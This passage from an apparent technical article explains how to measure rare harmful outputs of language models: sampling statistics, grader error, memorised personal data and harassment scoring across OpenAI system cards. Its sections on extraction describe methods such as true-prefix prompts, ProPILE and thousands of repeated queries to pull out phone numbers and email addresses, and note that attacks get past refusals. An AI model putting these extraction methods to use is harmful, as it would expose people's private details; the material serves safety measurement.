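Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the team raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, violations made up 20 percent of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. The same could happen in the example above, where one violation in the lowest group would have added 1,000 and tripled the total. Pinterest therefore tracks the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give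 the same precision. With the fourth power, it fell to about 1 percent of the actual sample.

### Combining machine and human labels

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, is to have the machine grade every reply and measure its average error on a random sample that people also grade. Suppose the machine flags 100 replies per 100,000. In a random sample of 20,000, it flags 20, while reviewers find 11 violations. It has overcounted by 9 in 20,000, or 45 per 100,000, so the corrected rate is 55 per 100,000. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method needs the human-graded sample to have the same share of violations as the traffic.

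Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when reviewers label a random sample. For rare failures, it still takes a lot of labels. The table applies their variance formulas to the grader in the worked example, with unlimited machine labels and a target relative error of 20 percent:

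| Method | Random human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 55,000 |
| Human labels alone | 45,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 45,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 25,000 |

The basic method is no better than ignoring the grader, because this grader makes about as many errors as there are violations. The tuned version gives the grader's labels a weight of about one half, which suits a grader whose flags are right half the time.

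Design-based supervised learning also corrects machine labels with human ones, and it lets the tester give some items a higher chance of human review, as long as those chances are known. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used it to check the redaction of police reports. For rare failures, this is probably the best use of a small budget, since the machine grades every reply and people mostly review the suspicious ones.

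The tester has to keep some randomness in choosing which cases people review. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a strategy of giving people the texts the grader is least confident about. If reviewers see only the 500 least confident cases, they will miss the grader's confident errors, and no weighting can correct for that.

### Many replies to the same user

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but one user who repeatedly tries to get insults about a colleague may receive ten harassing replies. The relative error is 13 percent if 60 harassing replies went to 60 users, but about 41 percent if six users received ten each, because the tester has in effect seen only six events.

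Repeat users matter little in a random sample from ChatGPT, where few users are likely to appear more than once, but they matter more for the travel agency if its 100,000 turns come from 2,000 customers. If none of those turns contains harassment, the rule of three applies to the number of customers. Up to about 0.15 percent of customers might still receive harassing replies, and if each received several, the rate per turn could be well above 3 per 100,000.

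A cluster bootstrap allows for the similarity among one user's replies. The tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps each user's replies together, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, combines this method with a correction for grader error. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redraws the papers, draws new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula. The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when the sample contains no failures, because every redraw gives a rate of zero.

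### Failures too rare for any sample

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. One reply is therefore not enough to measure how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer. Researchers have used that probability to estimate failures they have not yet seen.

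The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addressed the narrower question of how often random inputs would make a model produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for such inputs often find none for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero.

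In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a failure. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that a reply shows the failure and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extending the line from one prompt in 1,000 to one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which will not hold if users change their wording to get around refusals.

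The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with prompts written by a language model. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among up to 90,000 was to produce the harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specified sentence. In a smaller test on whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. None of the tests covered harassment or personal data. They also forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they sampled, while a large service handles billions of requests a day.

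Angell and colleagues estimate p with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, where 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. They tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

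They also found that p can change enormously with the wording. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was zero when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14 percent when asked for ways to degrade someone on the basis of their gender. To forecast the risk from untested prompts, the researchers reworded 309 requests 25 times each and used 30 percent of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the worst of the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but this test was easier than that of Jones and colleagues because both groups contained rewordings of the same requests and the second group was only about twice as large.

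Both methods still need a good grader. With a grader whose specificity is 0.9995, a tester would measure a failure rate of about 5 in 10,000 on a prompt that never causes a failure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by calculating the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model. A tester could do the same with a known phone number, but harassment can take many forms, so a person or an automated grader has to judge each reply.

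## Measuring memorised personal data

If a tester already knows which phone number to look for, a program can check whether the reply contains that exact number, so no grader is needed. Choosing the prompt is harder, because a model may complete the number after one prompt and never produce it after another. A correct answer may also be a good guess rather than a sign of memorisation.

### What the tester already holds

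In a true-prefix test, the tester gives the model the text that comes just before a personal detail in a training document. The detail counts as extracted if the model continues with it exactly. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 percent of them. The smallest model they tested from the same family, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7 percent. Memorisation also increased with longer training.

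This test requires the training text, so only the developer can run it unless the training data is public. Few users would type the sentences that preceded an address on an old web page, so the rate is a better guide to what the model has retained than to what users will see.

ProPILE, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, lets people use details they know about themselves to test whether a model has memorised their personal data. A customer of the travel agency could use it to check for her phone number. In the simplest form, the pair, she gives the model her name and looks for the number in its output. In a triplet she also gives her email address, and in a quadruplet her home address as well. The extra details help to distinguish her from other people with the same name, but they also give the model more information from which to guess the number.

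A tester who starts with no personal data can ask the model for a list of phone numbers and check whether they appear in the training data. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case in which the tester knows the details of a few other people in the same training data and puts them in the prompt as examples.

### One answer or thousands

The usual definition of extraction allows the model one answer. A detail s is extractable from a prefix c if it is the most probable of all continuations of the same length:

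s = argmax f(s′ | c)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to a continuation s′. In practice, testers use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step but does not always produce the most likely whole sequence. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this yes-or-no test is the standard one in research and in the reports that accompany new models.

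Deployed models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and users can ask again. Suppose a phone number consists of four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance of the whole number in one try is the product, p = 0.001. If some other token is more likely at any of the four steps, the greedy answer is wrong and the tester records no memorisation. But the chance that the number appears at least once in n independent tries is

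1 − (1 − p)^n

which is 9.5 percent for 100 tries and 63 percent for 1,000. After 2,995 tries it reaches 95 percent. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposed reporting results in this form, as the number of tries that gives a chosen chance of success.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can compute p in a single pass over the known number instead of making the 2,995 tries. Some companies hide these probabilities, and the tester then has to draw samples and count how often the number appears, using the upper limits from the previous section if it never does. The value of p depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, so a report should give both.

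Nakka and colleagues tested two older open models, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B, and found that repeated and varied queries raised the extraction rate up to fivefold over a single query. The formula helps explain why hundreds of tries do not bring hundreds of times as many leaks. Extra tries mainly reveal details with a middling p, because those with p near one come out on the first try and those with p near zero stay hidden. Part of the increase came from better prompts, because they used details they had already extracted to look for more.

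For diffusion language models, the tester has to average p over several runs, because these models start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can change from run to run. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models leaked substantially less personal data than models that write from left to right. Leakage rose when the diffusion models filled in fewer positions at each step.

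### Names that appear only in the inputs

Fine-tuning records often contain many names that the model is never supposed to write. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They trained the models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so the names were in the inputs but not in the text the models had to produce.

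The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and took one greedy answer. The table shows how many names came out, with the number of different names in brackets:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
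| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The hospital's records are private, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised them before fine-tuning. The hits in the middle column are presumably common names that fit the first letter, or names that also occurred in the prefix. Fine-tuning lowered the count for the two largest models. It more than tripled the total for Llama 3.2 1B, but the number of different names stayed at 15. The small models do seem to leak data from their inputs, but a tester who looked only at the right-hand column would greatly overstate the leakage.

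How often a name appeared in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was about ten times as high. Developers therefore can't test only the names that occur often.

The number of tries also affected which protection looked best. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, while preference training teaches the model to favour masked text over text with names. In the greedy test, a model trained with differential privacy revealed no names. When Szep and colleagues drew 32 answers per prefix, however, preference training gave better protection.

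### Whether a right answer shows memory

Anyone who knows that Maria Lopez works at a company called Acme can guess that her email address is maria.lopez@acme.com. A model can make the same guess without having seen the address.

Many tests use email addresses from Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse in 2001. In a common test set of 3,333 people from these emails, Nakka and colleagues found only 404 different domains (the part of an address after the @ sign). The 30 most common domains covered about 45 percent of the people, and the part before the @ sign often followed a few predictable patterns. For their own experiments, they kept only one person per domain.

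This makes some recent results hard to interpret. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran an Enron test on newer models and scored them from 0 to 100, where 100 means no leakage. GPT-4o scored 99.5 and "GPT-5" scored 11.5. They report a 21.7-point fall in overall privacy from GPT-4o to "GPT-5", and the Enron test accounts for 21.6 of those points. But the model they call GPT-5 is gpt-5-mini, a smaller version. It would be surprising if a small model had memorised so many more old email addresses, and guessing more often could produce the same score.

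Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.5 when the prompt contained no examples and 2.0 when it contained five, although the model had memorised the same amount in both cases. The examples may have helped it recall addresses, but they also gave it a pattern to copy.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, propose a control that they call Cue-Resistant Memorization. For each test item, they measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

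overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target / length of the target

Suppose the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number, and the phone number to be extracted differs from it only in the last digit. The shared string has nine digits, so the overlap is 0.9. The tester then calculates the extraction rate only for items whose overlap is below a chosen limit. (For email addresses and phone numbers, the researchers adapt the formula to the format.)

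They applied this to three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, using names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the models' public training data. When prompted with the 100 preceding tokens, the largest model correctly completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. When they counted only items with an overlap below 0.5, the rate dropped to nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers were close copies of a fax number or extension in the prompt.

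When the prompt contained only a name, or a name and one other detail, the same model produced 172 correct email addresses, a rate of 0.06 percent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The model also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, but the digits of each were already in the email address supplied in the prompt. Only three of the 172 email addresses had also appeared in the true-prefix test, which would be surprisingly few if the model had relied on the same memory in both tests.

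The researchers also asked for lists of contact details without naming anybody. About 0.3 percent of what the largest model produced was real, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. They consider this negligible, partly because many results were generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". Finally, they tested eight methods of membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, and none did much better than chance.

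Luo and colleagues conclude that cues in the prompt explain most reported leakage better than memorisation does. Their evidence is strong for the models they tested, because those models also reconstructed details from outside the training data when the overlap was high. It supports a general claim less well, because the models are older and much smaller than today's leading ones, and Subramani and colleagues found that memorisation grows with model size. The control can also exclude details that a model has memorised. For example, the address maria.lopez@acme.com overlaps heavily with its owner's name and employer, so the test leaves it out even if the model has memorised it. The formula also misses clues that share no characters with the answer, such as a city name from which a model can infer an area code.

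### When a guess is enough to do harm

A stalker can use a correctly guessed address just as well as a memorised one, so the person whose address the model reveals may not care how the model arrived at it. Wrong details can also do damage, as when ChatGPT gave the journalist Matt Novak the phone number of somebody else with his name.

The remedy depends on whether the model memorised a detail or inferred it. Deleting a record from the training data removes a memorised address, but not one that the model can work out from a naming convention. A guess may also add little to the danger if the person asking could have made it unaided. It therefore makes sense to report two rates, one for all correct details and one for those that only memorisation can explain. The overlap control helps measure the second rate but would make the first misleadingly low.

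### Controls for guessing

The tester should switch off search, stored memory of earlier chats and any other tool that could supply the answer, and keep the personal detail out of the prompt.

Asking the model about invented people shows what it writes when it has no memorised data about a person. If it gives the same kind of address with the same confidence for an invented Maria Lopez as for a real one, its answer about the real one is poor evidence of memorisation. But questions about an invented person have no correct answer, so this control can't show how often the model's guesses are right.

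To separate memorisation from guessing, the tester needs real personal details that were not in the training data. These could come from pages published after training ended or from records the developer held back. Suppose a model gives the right email address for 60 of 1,000 people in the training data and for 45 of 1,000 similar people outside it. Memorisation would account for about 15 correct addresses per 1,000. But with counts this small, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 35 per 1,000, so the tester has not shown that the model memorised anything. The two groups also have to be alike. If the people outside the training data are younger and mostly use Gmail, their addresses may be easier to guess.

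A developer can also plant invented records in the training data, with random phone numbers that nobody could infer. If the model later produces these numbers more often than equally random numbers that were left out, it must have memorised them. The result applies only to text that is similar to the planted records and repeated about as often in the training data.

Refusals complicate all of these tests, because a model may refuse to give a number it has memorised. Researchers have found attacks that get past such refusals, so a refusal does not show that the model has not memorised the number.

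### What comes out in ordinary use

In the tests described so far, someone tries to extract personal data from the model. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) instead examines replies to ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog post. The researchers could not see the companies' training data, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, excluding text the user had supplied. In the models of 2024, these matches made up 7 to 15 percent of the average reply. The researchers found similar rates in 58,164 conversations from WildChat and 14,675 from another public collection.

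These figures don't measure how often models leak personal data. A phone number is much shorter than 50 characters, so a reply could reveal one without counting as a match, while a long enough stock phrase would count even if it contained no personal data. For news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of the models' training as for later ones. The difference suggests some memorisation, but the overlap for later events suggests that much of the total is common phrasing.

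The 2025 paper on books later applied the repeated-sampling measure to copyrighted text. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) examined what models say about a person when given a name. Their tool, LMP2, gives the model unfinished statements about a named person, such as where the person lives, with the first two letters of the place supplied. It varies the wording and the letters, then ranks the answers. They tested eight models with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Then 303 EU residents used the tool to test GPT-4o on their own names, and another 155 answered a survey.

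For famous people, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right about at least 83 percent of the dates of birth they gave. A model can't guess a full date of birth from a name, so this is good evidence of memory. For ordinary people, 45 percent of GPT-4o's top answers were correct, by the participants' own account, but the accuracy depended heavily on the kind of detail:

| Detail | Participants who chose it | Correct |
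|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The details at the top either have few possible values or can be guessed from a name. GPT-4o also correctly gave the number of people a participant had killed in seven of eight cases, presumably because the answer is nearly always zero. Accuracy was 50 percent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28 percent among those who did not.

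Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model was not simply giving the most common answer, because it was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes. The tool's design weakens this argument. One letter pair in the prompts always comes from the true answer, and the random pairs always contain a vowel, so for someone with blue eyes, "bl" can only appear as the true pair. The tool subtracts the model's results for an unnamed person, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

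GPT-4o may also have memorised some details about ordinary people. Its accuracy was 61 percent for details that participants had seen or put online and 32 percent for the rest. But people may be more likely to post details that are easy to guess, such as their gender or the languages they speak. On this evidence, GPT-4o has memorised a good deal about famous people, and its answers about everybody else are mostly guesses. Its accuracy for phone numbers was zero, but too few participants tested theirs for this to mean much.

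### A rate per 100,000 turns

None of these studies gives a rate of memorised personal data per 100,000 real turns, and there may be no published figure. The extraction tests measure the share of chosen details that the model outputs, not the share of ordinary replies that contain memorised personal data. The large study of ChatGPT traffic by Williams and colleagues measures rates across real turns but has no category for personal data.

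A developer could use the methods of the last two sections to measure how often a model's replies contain memorised personal data. Suppose the developer randomly samples a million replies from real traffic, with names left in and under strict access rules, and a program finds 5,000 that contain a phone number, email or home address. In 4,600 of these, the detail also appears in the conversation, a retrieved page or a tool result, so the model may have copied it. The developer searches the training data for the details in the other 400 replies and finds matches for 120. Reviewers then exclude 90 of those because the details belong to companies, public offices or fictional characters. The remaining 30 replies give a rate of 3 per 100,000, with a 95 percent interval from 2.0 to 4.3.

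Some of those 30 may still be lucky guesses. If tests on comparable people outside the training data suggest that the model would have guessed ten of them, the rate of memorised data falls to about 2 per 100,000. That rate would be too low if the program missed details, and it excludes people whom a reply identifies only by age, job and town. The 280 details that were not in the training data need a separate count, since some may be correct guesses and others may send callers to a stranger.

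Outsiders can try the same with WildChat and a large collection of web text. But WildChat lacks many of the names that could prompt a leak, and outsiders can't be sure what was in the training data.

### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not contain personal data. One reason given, according to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), was that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to particular people. On this view, people would have rights over the training data but not over the model.

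The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a different position that December. According to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*, the board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data of people in its training data is insignificant, both through deliberate extraction and through ordinary queries, taking into account the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

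For deliberate extraction, the repeated-sampling measure is more informative than the greedy test. A phone number with p = 0.001 passes the greedy test, but someone with a script could make 3,000 short queries in an afternoon. The contents of the prompt also matter. Many people could supply a name and an employer, but few have the exact text that preceded a number in the training data. A high true-prefix rate is therefore a warning, while name-based tests better reflect what a stranger could do.

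For ordinary queries, the relevant figure is the leak rate per 100,000 turns, which is missing. Even a low rate could be hard to call insignificant in a service with a billion users. The opinion does not settle whether to judge the likelihood per query, per person or for the whole service.

Tests for memorised data also need to control for guessing. If a model is just as accurate about people who were never in its training data, its answers are weak evidence that it has memorised anyone's data, although the company may still be responsible for the product's output. A model fine-tuned on customer records needs a new assessment.

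How a company releases a model also affects which means are reasonably likely to be used. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit the number of queries and remove personal data from replies before users see them. Anybody who downloads an open model can run it without those limits and read the token probabilities directly.

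## Measuring harassing and hateful output

Harassment has no fixed wording that a program could search for, so testers need a way to judge each reply. The first benchmarks used an automatic score for rude language. Developers now mostly have a language model judge each reply against a written policy, so the measured rate of harassment depends on the policy's wording and how the judging model applies it.

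### From toxicity scores to written policies

In 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. The tester has a model continue each opening 25 times and scores every continuation with Perspective API. The two main results are the average of each opening's highest score and the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

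This test suited the models of the time, which only continued a text, and it showed that harmless openings could lead to toxic continuations. But it includes no user or request, so it can't distinguish an insult that somebody asked to have translated from one the model added. The worst of 25 continuations is also a poor measure of how often users see abuse. A model that writes something toxic 3 percent of the time would do so at least once in 25 tries for 53 percent of openings.

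The results also depended on a scoring service that Google kept updating. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored older outputs with a newer version and found that the ranking of models changed. Once Google closes the service at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to reproduce the scores.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 prompts that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chat model. Classifiers trained on social media posts did poorly on them, partly because chat users often present harmful requests as role-play. The toxicity labels describe the prompts, so the dataset can test classifiers but does not show how often a model replies with abuse. A model may reply courteously to an insult, or comply with a polite request for a cruel message about a colleague.

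Replaying real conversations and grading the new replies fills that gap.

### What the grader sees

In the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues, the grader labels only the last reply in each conversation. Its input includes the model's private reasoning when the label is for deception, but not when it is for harassment or hate.

Labelling only the last reply keeps the count simple, because an insult in an earlier turn is counted under that turn. The grader still needs to read the earlier turns to understand the last one. For example, "She gets home at six and the house is empty until eight" is useful information for a plumber, but it is part of a threat in a message to the new partner of a user's ex-wife, after the user has said he wants to frighten them both.

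OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violent activities in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also describes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and a grader labels every reply in the conversation. This method would also suit harassment, since a model may only gradually join in a user's mockery of a colleague.

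A tester who grades whole conversations should also report the share of conversations with at least one violation. If 98 percent of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33 percent chance of containing a violation.

### Quotation, fiction, slurs and requested insults

One missing grading rule can distort a model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's hate prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, but the grader had counted them as failures. If a grader with the same fault labelled live traffic, every faithful translation of a hateful post would add to the measured rate of hate.

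Quotation needs a similar rule. The travel agent's assistant may summarise a customer's insults, but it should not add that the staff deserved them.

On a natural reading of OpenAI's definition, an insult from one invented character to another is not harassment, but it is if the target has the name, school and appearance of a real classmate. Hate is harder to excuse as fiction, because a story can work as propaganda even if all its characters are invented. A policy on hate must therefore depend on whether the story as a whole promotes the contempt its characters express.

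Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them. A gay man may want a party invitation that uses a word his friends call each other, but the same word in a note to a neighbour could be hateful. The grader knows only what the conversation reveals about the user. Graders can judge the word by its target and purpose, and accept what users say about themselves unless something else in the conversation contradicts it.

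When a user asks for insults, the grader needs to know whether the user is also the target. A professor who asks for a roast of his own baldness has agreed to it, but if he asks for one of his head of department, she hasn't. The policy also needs to specify whether a joke about her for a retirement party is treated differently from an anonymous message to her. Pairs of examples that differ only in whether the user is the target, with opposite verdicts, are probably more useful to a grader than another paragraph of definitions.

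### How far graders agree

When failures are rare, the share of replies on which two graders give the same label is almost useless as a measure of agreement. Suppose two graders each flag 60 of 100,000 replies, and 30 of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 99.94 percent of replies, although each grader did not flag half of the replies the other flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

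kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who flag so rarely would agree 99.88 percent of the time by chance, because both would label nearly every reply acceptable. Kappa is therefore about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Automated systems can disagree widely about whether a sentence is hateful. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Some systems treated a slur as hateful even in an otherwise positive sentence, while others considered the context. Newer models have since replaced several of these systems, but a tester can still use the same method on any grader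 by changing only the group named in a sentence and checking whether the verdict changes.

Dialect is a known source of error in people's labels too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that the classifiers of that time were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The bias came from the human labels in the training data. When annotators were told which dialect a tweet was in, they labeled fewer of those tweets offensive. This suggests telling reviewers the dialect, or choosing reviewers who speak it. A language model can also agree closely with human labels because it shares their bias.

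Errors in less common languages are easy to overlook. If 5 percent of the traffic is in Polish, a random sample of 20,000 replies contains about 1,000 in Polish. At a rate of 60 harassing replies per 100,000, probably none of those 1,000 is harassing, so the tester can't tell how well the grader recognises harassment in Polish. To find out, the tester needs a separate set of Polish examples, labelled by people who know Polish insults.

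People differ about what is abusive, so some disagreement will remain even after the tester improves the policy, and the tester can report a range. Suppose three reviewers read the 60 replies flagged in a sample of 100,000. If all three call 35 of them harassment, and only one or two say the same of the other 25, the rate is between 35 and 60 per 100,000, depending on how many reviewers must agree. This range is separate from the sampling error. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they give no agreement figures for harassment or hate.

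### OpenAI's challenge-set scores

OpenAI calls its challenge set the Production Benchmarks. A score is the share of replies that do not violate the policy, so higher is better. These are the scores from the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |

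Harassment had the lowest score of the nine categories for all four models. OpenAI chose the prompts in each category for their difficulty, and some sets may be harder than others, so harassment is not necessarily the most common failure. On prompts that had caused trouble before, GPT-5.5 still produced harassment about 18 percent of the time when it ran without OpenAI's other safeguards.

OpenAI stopped reporting a separate harassment score in July 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* merged the harassment and hate evaluations into one, called "Hate", to remove overlaps between them. On the merged evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.982, while GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, each score 1.000.

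The perfect score doesn't show that the problem is solved, because GPT-5.5 had scored 0.822 for harassment and 0.868 for hate only three months earlier. Removing the mistaken translation failures could explain some of the rise in the hate score, but not a perfect score on an evaluation that is supposed to include harassment. The prompts, the grading or the version of the model must have changed. The columns for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still show 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943, which are the old scores for hate alone. The apparent improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 therefore seems to be based on scores from two different tests.

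OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update of ChatGPT's models, gives scores for the everyday "Instant" models and their successors, at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Model | Hate (merged) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 |

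OpenAI does not report the number of prompts, but one failure in 57 would give a score of 0.982, and two would give 0.965. If the set is that small, the scores in the table differ by at most two replies, and a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent on such prompts. OpenAI found no significant difference in hate between the August models and the June update. The merged test is now too easy for its scores to rank these models, and the cards no longer include the harassment test, which could still separate them.

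In September, OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra and extended it to cover the model's actions as well as its words. It reported that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation. It also warned against comparing scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI published a newer card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

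Even two cards that report the same test can give different results for the same model. Williams and colleagues took their challenge-set figures from the GPT-5.4 card, where GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1 percent of the hate prompts. The GPT-5.5 card puts GPT-5.2's failure rate at 7.3 percent. Both cards give 5.7 percent for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 according to the first card but fell according to the second. OpenAI explains that it retests the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat. A tester who wants to measure a trend should therefore save the old replies and run the new grader on them to see how much of a change comes from the grader.

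### The same models in real use

GPT-5.4's harassment score of 0.790 means it failed on 21.0 percent of the challenge prompts. In ChatGPT, graders found 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, or 0.06 percent, which is about 330 times lower. The next table gives Williams and colleagues' figures for four models. Forecast and actual rates are per 100,000 turns, and the forecasts come from replaying old conversations with the new model.

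| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment: challenge-set failures | 24.1% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Harassment: forecast | – | 38.6 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| Harassment: actual | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate: challenge-set failures | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate: forecast | – | 20.2 | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Hate: actual | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The simulation underestimated harassment in all three releases, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. A consistent error like this is easier to correct than an erratic one. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average factor from the two earlier releases gives about 68 per 100,000, close to the actual 63.4. Nobody registered this correction in advance, so it is only a suggestion for the next forecast. It would not work for hate, because the simulation's estimates were too low for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but too high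 for GPT-5.2.

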